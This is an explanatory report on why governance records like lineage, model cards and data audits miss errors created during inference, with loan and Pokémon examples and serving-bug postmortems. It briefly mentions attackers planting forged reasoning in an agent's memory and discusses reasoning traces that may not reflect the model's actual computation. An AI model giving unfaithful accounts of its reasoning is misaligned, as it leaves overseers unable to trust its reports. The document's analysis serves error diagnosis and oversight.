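# Limits of data lineage, model cards and training-data audits for catching errors created during inference

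## What governance records hold and what happens when a model answers

AI governance, the effort to keep AI systems accountable and under control, depends largely on records. Organisations that build or use these systems keep them partly because customers and regulators ask for them, and partly so that someone can work out what happened after a failure. Some records describe the data a model learned from. Others describe the finished model, including what its developer intended it for, how it scored on tests and where it performs badly. When people use the model, their software may also store what they typed, the documents it supplied with the question, and the model's answer.

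A large language model (a program that has learned from a great deal of text how to continue text) performs a very long computation to get from a question to an answer. A mistake can arise during that computation even when the data, the documents and the question were all fine. To judge whether the usual records would show such a mistake, we need to know roughly what happens in the computation and exactly what each record contains.

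### From prompt to answer

Developers train a model by adjusting its weights, which set the strength of the connections inside the network. During *inference*, someone runs the trained model on an input, and the weights stay the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a person who asks for a travel plan. The model uses what it learned about geography, transport and food to produce an itinerary, which need not appear in its training data.

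The software first splits the input, or prompt, into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes each layer as an attention step, which mixes in information from earlier tokens, followed by a small network, which transforms the result. The numbers that the layers compute for each token are the model's *activations*. There are a great many, and none has a label that a person could read.

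The model uses the last layer's numbers for the last token to compute one score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67%, 24% and 9%.

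The software then has to pick a token. It can always take the most probable one ("greedy" decoding), but *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (2025) notes that this can lead to unnatural text. The common alternative is to draw at random according to the probabilities, so the second token in the toy case would come up about one time in four. Operators can also exclude less probable tokens from the draw. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, while nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to more than a chosen threshold (a threshold of 90% would drop the 9% token here). Because the draw is random, the same model can give different answers to the same prompt with no change to its weights or training data.

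The software appends the chosen token to the input and runs the model again for the next one. *Queueing, Predictions, and LLMs* (2025) describes the loop as continuing until a special end token appears or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer y₁ … yₙ to a prompt x is therefore a product:

Pr(y | x) = Pr(y₁ | x) × Pr(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × Pr(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The probability of each token after the first depends on the tokens the model has already produced. If the ninth token is wrong, the model still uses it as an input when calculating the tenth. Later tokens can contradict it, but the ordinary generation loop has no step that deletes it. The probabilities measure how likely a token is as a continuation of the text so far, not whether the text is true.

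Redoing all the arithmetic for each new token would be slow. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes the usual solution: the software processes the whole prompt once, keeps part of the result in a cache, and computes new values only for the newest token. Some activations therefore stay in memory while the model generates an answer, but the software keeps them to save time, and no one stores them as a record.

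### What reasoning models and agents add

A reasoning model uses the same loop, but its developers have trained it to write out intermediate steps before it answers. These steps are called its *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought. The software appends their tokens to the input like any others, so the final answer depends on them too.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* prints two responses to a riddle about something dark that lives high up until someone grinds it and stays dry until someone drowns it. The model without reasoning immediately answered "sugar cube", then gave a fluent line-by-line justification, which claimed that a white cube looks dark in coffee. The reasoning model tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues before settling on the coffee bean. Both models received the same prompt, which contained no errors.

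A reasoning trace may be an incomplete or inaccurate record of how a model reached its answer. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and company reports. The provider, the organisation that supplies the model, may disclose the full trace, a summary of it, or neither. The displayed reasoning is also generated text, which may or may not match the hidden computation. Researchers call the degree to which a trace reflects what determined the answer its *faithfulness*. Yu and colleagues point out that reading a trace closely can't establish its faithfulness; someone has to alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

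An agent is a model that can act because the surrounding code, or scaffolding, gives it tools such as a web browser, a memory or a computer interface. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logging what software does, uses a question about the weather in Paris as its example. The model generates a request that names a weather tool and the location. The scaffolding runs the tool and adds the result ("rainy, 57°F") to the chat history, which becomes part of the model's input for the next round. One task can take many such rounds, and a mistake from an early round can appear in a later round's input looking like any other context.

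The trace and the activations together make up the *intermediate computation*, which is everything between the input and the final answer. In an agent, each round has its own intermediate computation.

A document about a model may leave out most of the system around it. In the safety report's example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

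### Records about data

*Data lineage* is a record of where data came from and how people or programs transformed it before it reached a model. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish it from provenance, a wider record that also covers ownership, custody and legal rights. Data engineers normally set up pipelines to record lineage automatically each time a job runs.

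Two open standards show what such a record looks like. *PROV-DM* (2013), from the web standards body W3C, describes *activities* that use and generate *entities*, such as files or tables, and *agents* (people, organisations or software) that are responsible for them. *PROV-DM* cautions that using an input doesn't prove that the output derives from it, since a painter may mix a colour that never reaches the canvas.

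OpenLineage's *Object Model* describes *jobs* that read and write *datasets*. Each execution of a job is a *run*, and an event is sent when the run starts and when it finishes. Optional fields can hold details such as the job's source code, a table's layout or an error message.

OpenLineage's documentation lists a model among the things that can count as a job, in which case the lineage graph shows the whole of inference as a single node. An event records what ran, how it ran, what it used and what came out. The documented fields for how it ran are details such as the scheduled time, the parent job and any error message.

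Darapaneni and colleagues argue that lineage for generative systems should record, for every response, what the user asked, which passages the search step supplied, which template combined them, and how the operator had configured the model. This improves on a record that stops at the training set, but all four items exist before the model generates the first token of its answer.

A *datasheet* is a document that a dataset's creators write about it. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, took the idea from electronics, where components come with sheets of operating characteristics and test results. Creators answer questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what others should use it for, and who maintains it. One question is explicitly about errors and noise. Gebru and colleagues recommend that creators read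 the questions before collecting any data and answer them by hand as the work proceeds, because the questions are partly meant to prompt reflection. They also state that a datasheet does not verify or prove what a dataset contains.

A *training-data audit* is an inspection of a training set for errors, bias, illegal content, licence problems or questions that also appear in the tests. The developer can carry it out, and so can outsiders if the data is open. *AI Data Transparency* (Worth, Snaith et al., 2024) recounts the scandal that broke in December 2023 over more than a thousand instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a public collection of images and captions. By then, the image generator Stable Diffusion had already been trained on LAION-5B.

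### Records about the model

A *model card* documents a trained model, whereas a datasheet documents the data used to train it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that developers release each model with a record of one or two pages. Its nine suggested sections include the intended uses, the uses to avoid, the test data, the results and the caveats. Mitchell and colleagues cared most about reporting results by group, because a face classifier can have good average results and still fail on darker-skinned women. Their template also has a section on training data, which they note developers may be unable to fill in.

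A *system card* does the same job for a whole deployed system. Meta has published system cards for the recommender systems behind its products, and Worth and colleagues found that the cards tend to mention "multiple models" without naming them. Developers of frontier language models use the term for the long document that accompanies a release and includes the results of capability and safety tests. The developer writes both kinds of card and publishes them at release.

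### Records of single runs

Once a model is in service, both the provider and the deployer (the organisation that uses the model in its own work) can log each call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, which are still in development, use an inference entry to represent one call from a client to a model. A *prompt and response log* built on these entries can hold the text sent to and from the model, including tool requests and their results.

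A log may also hold no text. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* recommends logging the name of the model that responded, the number of input and output tokens, and the reason generation stopped, but logging the input messages is opt-in. Reasoning can also be recorded only as a number. Traceloop, a vendor of monitoring tools, documents a field for the number of reasoning tokens an OpenAI model used. A log with only that field would show that the model used, for example, 4,000 reasoning tokens on a problem, but not what they contained.

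A *retrieval log* records each search when a system looks through a collection of documents and adds the best passages to the prompt. OpenTelemetry's retrieval fields store the query text and each retrieved document's identifier and match score. Darapaneni and colleagues would also record which document each passage came from and which access filter applied.

*AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) presents a small software library that records sources, retrievals, data transformations, inferences, decisions and human sign-offs in one chain. Each entry carries a cryptographic fingerprint that depends on the entry before it, so a later edit breaks the chain. In 2,000 trials, the library detected every edit, deletion, insertion and reordering. Nakrani states that it does not check whether the captured information is correct. The library records each inference with links to its sources and fingerprints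 it in the same way whether the conclusion is right or wrong.

Many systems lack records of this quality. Worth and colleagues examined 54 systems named in incident reports from January 2022 to March 2024 and could not identify the underlying model for 29 of them. Better disclosure would fix this. The harder case is a system whose records are all present and accurate.

| Record | Before or during use | Whole model or one run | Intermediate computation |
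|---|---|---|---|
| Data lineage | Before; also during use if the deployer extends it to prompts and documents | The whole model, through its data; one run if extended | No |
| Datasheet | Before | The whole model, through its data | No |
| Training-data audit | Before, or after release | The whole model, through its data | No |
| Model card | Before, at release | The whole model | No |
| System card | Before, at release | The whole system | Not from users' runs; some quote excerpts from tests |
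| Prompt and response log | During | One run | The reasoning trace, if the provider discloses it and someone stores it; no activations |
| Retrieval log | During | One run | No |

Suppose an insurer's assistant has to decide whether a claim arrived within 30 days of an accident. The accident was on 3 March and the claim arrived on 9 April, 37 days later, but the assistant replies that the claim is in time. The lineage record traces the policy document to the current version, the retrieval log shows the right clause, and the model card gives an accurate test score. The prompt log contains both dates, correctly typed, followed by the wrong answer. All these records are correct. The miscount is an inference error, meaning that it arose while the model was running and was not in any of the inputs.

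## Errors that form during reasoning

It is easy to see where the insurer's assistant went wrong, but in a trace of several hundred steps that draws on documents and tool results, a wrong answer could have started almost anywhere. Working out whether it started during inference requires a systematic procedure.

### A test for inference errors

An *inference error* is a mistake that appears in a model's recorded run but was not already in the model's weights, the prompt, the retrieved documents or the tool results. To identify one, a reviewer holds those four things fixed, reads the run from the beginning to the first step that is false or doesn't follow from what came before, and checks whether any of the four already contained the mistake. The first bad step matters most because later steps may be valid deductions from a false starting point.

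A reviewer can check the prompt, the documents and the tool results for an error by reading them. The weights are harder to check because nobody can search them for a false sentence. The nearest substitute is to ask the model about the same point in other contexts. If it makes the same false claim every time, it probably learned that claim in training. If it usually gets the point right but got it wrong in this run, the weights don't contain the error in any straightforward sense.

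In *Verify Before You Commit*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply a similar standard to agents, judging each step by whether the task, the earlier steps and the evidence available at that moment support it. They call an unsupported step "unfaithful", though they don't measure whether the text reflects the model's computation. They list six types of violation: missing assumptions, invalid preconditions, unjustified inferences, circular reasoning, contradictions and overgeneralisations. In one example, an agent correctly answers "Animorphs", the name of a book series, but gets there by assuming, without verifying it, that a phrase refers to one of the series' books. That assumption presupposes the answer.

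The test is less clear-cut when documents are missing. *MemTrace* (2026), a study of errors in systems with long-term memory, uses the term "response error" only for cases where the model had all the necessary evidence and still answered wrongly. If a search fails to find a policy clause and the model invents one, *MemTrace* would count this as a retrieval error. Under the test above, it is an inference error, because no document contained the invented clause. Someone repairing the system would want to know both that the search failed to find the clause and that the model invented one instead of reporting that it was missing.

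If a model queries a currency tool for the wrong date and gets the correct rate for that date, the result is accurate and the first error is the model's request. The test can't distinguish a reasoning mistake from a fault in the serving software, which can produce a wrong token even when all four fixed items are in order.

### A loan decision

In a hypothetical case, a bank uses a reasoning model to screen loan applications under two rules. An applicant's monthly debt payments may not exceed 40% of monthly income, and debts with fewer than 10 payments left don't count.

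The applicant earns 5,000 a month. She pays 1,400 on one debt, 200 on a second, and 450 on a car loan with 8 payments left. The car loan doesn't count, so her payments come to 1,600, or 32% of her income, and the bank should approve the loan.

The model lists all three debts correctly and notes the 8 remaining payments. It then adds all three debts to get 2,050, divides by 5,000 to get 41%, and refuses the loan. The policy and the application are both accurate, and the model copied the figures correctly. The first mistake is counting the car loan. Nothing in the inputs contains that mistake, so it is an inference error.

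The bank could have sent the same refusal for other reasons. If the search step had supplied last year's policy, which lacked the rule about short debts, the model would have reached 41% by correctly applying the wrong policy. If the applicant had typed 12 payments instead of 8, the model would have been right to count the loan. In all three versions the ratio is 41% and the bank refuses, so nobody can tell from the decision alone what went wrong.

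Now suppose the model counts the car loan and also copies the income as 5,500. It divides 2,050 by 5,500, gets 37.3%, and approves. The decision is correct, but only because one mistake offset the other. A reviewer who checks only whether decisions are correct would pass this run, even though the same two mistakes could produce a wrong decision for the next applicant.

### A record of where the reasoning failed

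Yu and colleagues propose a diagnostic record with five fields for cases like these. An evaluator marks each field 1 if the evidence confirms a failure, 0 if it rules one out, and "unknown" if it is inconclusive.

| Field | A failure means that | Example from the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported premise (U) | A step relies on a fact that the evidence doesn't support | The model gives the income as 5,500 |
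| Invalid inference (I) | A step doesn't follow from its premises | The model notes 8 remaining payments and counts the car loan anyway |
| Dependent reuse (P) | A later step depends on a confirmed error | The 450 goes into the total of 2,050, and the total goes into the 41% |
| Answer–trace consistency (C) | The answer contradicts the visible reasoning | The trace ends at 41%, above the limit, but the model approves the loan |
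| Action (A) | The system breaks a policy that someone fixed in advance | The bank requires a person to check every refusal, and the system sends the letter without a check |

The record also marks the earliest confirmed premise or inference failure. This may not be the first error if the evaluator couldn't determine whether an earlier step was correct.

The U field covers more than inference errors, because Yu and colleagues also include premises that are out of date or that a search retrieved wrongly. An evaluator would mark U both for an income of 5,500 that appears nowhere in the application and for the use of last year's policy document, but only the income is an inference error. The A field can record a failure even when the reasoning is sound, because a correct refusal still breaks the bank's rule if nobody checked it.

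Yu and colleagues apply the record to two real traces. In the first, a model had to find the remainder when 1024 × 1047 × 1050 × 1053 is divided by 33. It gave the remainder of 1024 as 29 instead of 1, got the other three wrong too, multiplied all four, and answered 27. The correct answer is 3. The evaluators marked I and P but not C, because the answer agreed with the faulty working. Replacing 27 with 3 would not correct the errors in the derivation.

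The other problem was about which pairs of three statements are enough to identify a two-digit number. The model showed that the first statement identifies 43 when combined with either of the others. It then wrongly claimed that the second and third are enough together, although both give only the difference between the digits. It never used this claim again, and its final choice contradicted its earlier, valid results, so the evaluators marked I and C but not P. The repair here has to include the step that turns the results into an answer.

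Two annotators independently coded 48 traces and placed the first error at the same point in 41. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was 0.65 for unsupported premises, 0.73 for invalid inferences and 0.86 for reuse. Both worked from traces already divided into steps, and a different division could move the first error. When the provider hides the trace, an evaluator can recalculate the remainder and find that 27 is wrong, but has to mark the location of the mistake as unknown.

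### How one error leads to others

A long trace gives even a small error rate many chances to do damage. If each step goes wrong with probability p, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one error in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reasoning step has a probability p of error, the chance of at least one error in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1% and n = 200, this is about 18%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the formula to find how long a task can be before the chance of finishing it without error falls to a chosen level s, which is ln(s) / ln(1 − p) steps. For a 50% chance, an error rate of 1% allows about 69 steps, and 0.1% allows about 693. The paper states that this assumes a constant error rate with independent steps, and no correction of errors along the way.

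Neither assumption holds well for language models, since each step becomes part of the input to the next. Suppose, for illustration, that the error rate is 0.1% until the model makes its first mistake and 10% from then on. The chance of at least one error in 200 steps is still 18%, because later errors can't change the chance of having a first one. But the expected number of errors rises from 0.2 to about 2. Someone who measures p as an average over whole runs, including the steps after a mistake, will overestimate how often the first mistake happens and underestimate how many follow it. A mistake doesn't always make the answer wrong, since the model can correct it, and some mistakes never affect the answer.

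*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gave an early account of how later errors can depend on earlier ones. It used three sets of questions on which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then defended it with at least one more false claim. ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 87%. A lack of knowledge doesn't explain the false claims they could identify. Zhang and colleagues argue that the models stuck to an early mistake and so made others they would otherwise have avoided.

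Sinha and colleagues tested the effect by altering the record of a model's earlier turns. They gave models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Both operations were easy, and most of the models got the first turn right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best model (Qwen3-32B) had its chance of having answered every turn correctly fall below 50% within 15 turns. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would produce the same drop.

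The decline could have come from the conversation getting longer or from the model's earlier mistakes affecting its later answers. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model updated the previous total correctly, so a wrong total carried over from an earlier turn didn't count as a new mistake. Accuracy fell somewhat even with an error-free history, which shows that length matters, and it fell further as the share of errors rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame the length problem but still did worse after a history of errors.

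With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the conversation was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less inclined to continue whatever pattern they see. They also note that the software had removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and that the new reasoning didn't refer back to the old answers. This is good evidence that earlier wrong answers don't inevitably make a language model less accurate. The result doesn't cover mistakes made earlier in the same reasoning trace, because those stay in the input.

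Asking models to check themselves was less effective. Some Gemma3 models improved at first, then ran out of space because the checks used so many tokens. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors when recalculating.

Sinha and colleagues looked for the same pattern beyond the artificial running-total task, in annotated failures from more realistic agent tests. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) and 33% on WebShop (online shopping) showed a similar pattern. These figures are rough because they come from reading other researchers' notes on failed runs, and because whether a single step in such tasks is correct is partly a matter of opinion.

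*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) found that unsupported claims tend to follow one another in factual writing. In Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported when the previous claim was unsupported as when it was supported, and the ratio rose with model size. Because a hard topic could produce runs of errors without one causing the next, Chakrabarti repeated the comparison on responses that contained both supported and unsupported claims, and the link remained.

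The paper's title makes the result sound worse than it is. On one benchmark, the share of supported claims rose from 37% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 75% for the largest. The larger models made fewer unsupported claims overall, but the ones they made were more likely to come one after another.

### Errors that a system saves

Agents often keep notes between tasks, or summarise a long task as they go and put the summary back into the input. An inference error can then remain in the notes or summary after the trace that produced it is gone.

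The test is harder to apply when software saves a model's conclusions for later runs. Suppose the loan model wrongly concludes on Monday that car loans always count, and the software saves this as a rule. On Tuesday the software supplies the rule with the prompt, and the model follows it and refuses another applicant. If an investigator examines only Tuesday's run, one of the fixed items already contains the mistake, so it isn't an inference error of that run. The investigator would have to trace the rule back to Monday's run to find out that a model had generated it.

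*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) describes a real case of this kind, in which an agent failed a task because it followed a wrong rule in its memory, even though the run that produced the rule contradicted it. The study examined tasks that an agent solved three times out of three without memory and then failed with it. In 52% of these cases, the failure traced back to a memory item that the agent followed, and in 20% the item itself was wrong. A language model made these judgments. Because the study selected cases where memory had done harm, the percentages don't show how often memory causes harm overall.

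Planted errors allow a more controlled measurement. *MemDoctor* (2026) altered values in an agent's memory and followed them through to its answers. The altered records raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points, and the agent cited them in 97% of its wrong answers. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the alterations were still in memory. The failure rate rose by 68 points when the altered record was the only source, but by only 10 points when other records or saved images still supported the right answer.

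An agent doesn't reliably remove false claims when it rewrites its notes. *KEEPER* (2026), a paper on training agents to write better notes, uses the term "self-consistency bias" for wrong claims that survive repeated rewrites of an agent's memory. It distinguishes claims that persist, those that return after being corrected, and those that disappear without correction. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) describes errors that persist, fade and re-emerge over a series of conversations. A wrong rule can also influence later runs, from which the agent then derives the same rule again, though *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) notes that this amplification isn't inevitable.

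Yu and colleagues suggest counting how many times a system reuses a false claim before anyone repairs it. In their hypothetical example, three later processes each have a 50% chance of selecting a stored claim, and each selected claim has a 20% chance of repair before use. The expected number of harmful uses is 3 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. Raising the repair rate to 60% halves it to 0.6. Nobody has good real-world values for this calculation. In their review of work up to August 2026, they found direct evidence of such reuse only in an experiment where attackers planted forged reasoning in an agent's memory. The experiment shows that reuse can happen, but not how often ordinary mistakes spread this way.

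### A false claim in a Pokémon game

Some errors have more than one origin. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the models, describes an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro to play Pokémon Blue. Joel Zhang, a developer independent of Google, built the software around the model. The agent kept a list of goals. Its record of recent actions was condensed into a summary every 100 turns, and the software compressed the summaries again every 1,000 turns.

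At one point in Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In the remakes, FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard instead wants an item called TEA, which doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue. The model concluded several times that it needed the TEA, and it spent many hours looking for it or trying to give it to the guard.

An inspection of the training data might have found nothing false, because the guard does want TEA in the remakes. The model mistakenly applied that fact to Pokémon Blue, even though the prompt had named the game. When the model first wrote that it needed the TEA, it drew on something it had learned in training, since neither the prompt nor the game had made that claim. By the test above, that step is an inference error to which training contributed heavily.

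The agent's notes could then keep such an error going. Google's report uses the term "context poisoning" for cases where false information about the game gets into many parts of the context, including the goals and the summary, and can take a very long time to undo. Once a false goal is in the notes, it is an input to every later round. Later steps can follow logically from it, so someone who examined only the last hundred turns would see an agent sensibly pursuing the goal on its list.

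Every 25 turns, a second instance of Gemini reviewed the same context, criticised the play and tried to point out hallucinations. The report nevertheless names this reviewer as one of the causes of the agent's fixations. In a second run, the model was told to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. It avoided several hallucinations from other games, but the instruction may also have kept it from using helpful knowledge. With two runs and no controlled comparison, the account can't show how much the training, the first mistaken step and the notes each contributed to the errors.

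### Whether every error is a training error

The Pokémon case raises the objection that every inference error is a training error that appears later. On this view, better training could have prevented any mistake a model makes, because its answers depend on weights set during training.

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes hallucinations to associations between pieces of text that the model learned in training, which fits this view. Snowballing also fits, because wrong answers already in the context strengthen the association with further wrong answers.

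Training does give a model a tendency to make a certain mistake in a certain kind of context, but the objection confuses that tendency with an individual mistake in one run. Suppose the loan model wrongly counts a short debt in one application out of 500. Its training explains why the rate is one in 500 and not one in 50,000, but doesn't identify the applicant whom the bank wrongly refused.

Experiments with fixed weights show how much a model's errors can depend on the run. Sinha and colleagues gave the same models clean and error-filled histories, and accuracy changed with the history. Chakrabarti changed how the software chose tokens once a model began to diverge from a stronger one, which reduced the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the response by 35–74% across six models without retraining. The stronger model supplied outside information, so the smaller models didn't correct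 themselves unaided. Still, the result shows that the weights alone don't determine how many errors a response contains.

If the software always picks the most probable token and the computation is exactly repeatable, the weights and the prompt together determine the whole answer, including any mistakes. An error is then predictable in principle, but the only general way to predict it is to run the model on that prompt. Similarly, the digits of two large numbers determine their product, but finding it still requires doing the multiplication.

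The critic is often right about the remedy. If a model keeps counting short debts, retraining may be the best fix, and the Qwen3 results suggest that training can greatly reduce some dispositions. If a model repeats a false statement from its training data, an audit of the data might have caught it. But a model trained on error-free data can still be prone to some errors, and a record of its training can at most show the bank that such mistakes are likely. Someone has to examine this run to find out that the model counted the car loan in this application.

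## Faults in the software that runs the model

A fault in the *serving software* can also make a model give a wrong answer. This software includes the code that routes each request to a server, the compilers that turn the model's mathematics into chip instructions, the code that picks tokens, the caches and the settings. A fault in any of these can make the same weights give a worse answer to the same prompt. The user sees only a bad answer, just as when a model miscalculates a car loan on working software.

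Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published two detailed accounts of such problems. The figures in both come from the company's own investigations.

### Three bugs in August 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes bugs that overlapped in August and September of that year. The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic's routing software started sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 by mistake to servers set up for prompts of up to a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers caused more short requests to go to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to them.

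The misrouting affected some users much more than others because the routing was "sticky". If someone's first message reached the wrong server, the follow-ups probably did too. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

On 25 August, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its servers that use Google's TPU chips. A feature meant to speed up generation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit the context. An answer to a question in English might include a Thai word, or generated code might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic undid the change on 2 September.

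The third bug goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic found that its TPU code occasionally dropped the most probable token even at a setting where the software should always pick it. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the cause to rounding. The model calculated probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. To save time, the compiler converted some operations to a 32-bit format, which keeps about seven. As a result, operations that should have identified the same token as most probable sometimes identified different ones.

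In a simplified example, the top token has a probability of 0.3144, which bf16 rounds up to 0.31445. One operation records 0.31445 as the highest value. Another works in 32 bits and keeps only the tokens that reach this value, so it drops the top token, which it reads as 0.3144.

In late August 2025, Anthropic rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate fault. The software used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens. This method should have caused, at most, small inaccuracies among the least probable tokens. Because of a compiler bug, it sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most probable token, but only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (a batch is a group of requests that the chips process together).

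Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and thought it might have affected Opus 3 and Sonnet 4, but never reproduced it in Sonnet 4. The company eventually switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

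Anthropic runs benchmarks before a release and tries changes on a small group first, but its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting. One reason it gives is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Another is that the evaluations were noisy. For example, if a model gets 90% of 500 test questions right, its score has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. A fault that ruined 0.8% of its answers would lower the score by less than one standard error.

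The best evidence was in users' conversations, but Anthropic's privacy controls limit when engineers can read these, especially if the user hasn't submitted them as feedback. The controls kept engineers from seeing the bad responses they needed to reproduce the bugs. Complaints were confusing because each bug had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers didn't immediately connect them with the change in traffic routing.

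### A bug and two decisions in spring 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) traces another set of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. The changes did not affect developers who called the models directly through Anthropic's API.

Only one of the changes was a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made earlier edits and tool calls. On 26 March, Anthropic released a change to make it cheaper and faster to resume a session after more than an hour's break. The software was meant to delete the old reasoning once, but it did so on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even reasoning from the current task could disappear. The model became forgetful,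 repeated itself and made odd tool choices until Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

The code had passed human and automated reviews as well as several kinds of tests. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. An unrelated change to the way Claude Code displayed reasoning hid it in most of the sessions where engineers might have noticed it. The engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

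The other two changes worked as Anthropic intended, but it misjudged how much they would worsen the model's answers. On 4 March, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because at high effort the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Its own tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort. It explained the change to users in the product, and reversed it on 7 April after they said they preferred better answers to faster ones.

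On 16 April, Anthropic added a length limit to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software places before a user's messages. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. Anthropic later removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

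### Prompts that the software builds wrongly

The gap can be much larger when one organisation runs a model that another developed. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the project behind the widely used open-source serving program vLLM, describes an attempt to use vLLM to run Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, a model with published weights. In a test of about 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 valid tool calls, compared with 218 from vLLM.

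Most of the difference came from the way vLLM built the prompt. Serving software converts a conversation into one long text, with markers that show who is speaking. vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model often continued the conversation in plain text when it should have called a tool. In some conversations, vLLM also converted an empty message into a list, which put a fragment of code in the prompt. After the model had finished, vLLM threw away usable tool calls because their identifiers weren't in exactly the expected format.

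After repairs, about 1,000 calls succeeded, but more than 300 still failed the checks. The model sometimes called tools that the current request didn't offer. Moonshot's service prevents this by blocking any token that would name an unavailable tool. vLLM didn't block these tokens, so part of the original gap came from mistakes by the model.

A log of what users typed would look normal in all of these cases. The article's advice for the subtlest faults is to inspect the exact sequence of tokens the software sends to the model.

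### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee the same answer

Answers can also vary when nothing is broken. Operators control the randomness of token choice with a setting called *temperature*. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) explains that the software divides every score by the temperature before applying softmax. In the earlier example of three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the top token's probability from 67% to about 87%. Temperature zero means greedy decoding, so the same prompt should always give the same text.

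Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. It adds 4 to 1,000, gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010. Neither order is a mistake, but a tiny difference in the model's scores can change which of two closely matched tokens ranks first, and every later token then follows from a different text.

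Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the effect on four models at temperature zero. They used 12 set-ups combining two types of GPU (the chips that run most models), two GPU counts and three batch sizes. At one point where the texts diverged, "know" was more probable than "have" in one set-up (49.75% to 43.91%), while "have" was slightly more probable in another (46.65% to 46.64%).

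The effect on test scores depended on the test. For a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1, accuracy on a set of 30 competition problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups, which is less than three problems. On MATH500, a larger set, it was about 1 point. But with bf16 arithmetic, the model produced different text in different set-ups for over 90% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 2.2% with 32-bit arithmetic.

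Researchers disagree about why the order of additions changes. Yuan and colleagues pointed to the many parallel operations on a GPU, which may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, also from 2025, disputes this, because a GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result every time. But the load on the server varies. When more people use it, the software processes larger batches, and at a different batch size it may group the additions differently. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server, even though no information passes between users.

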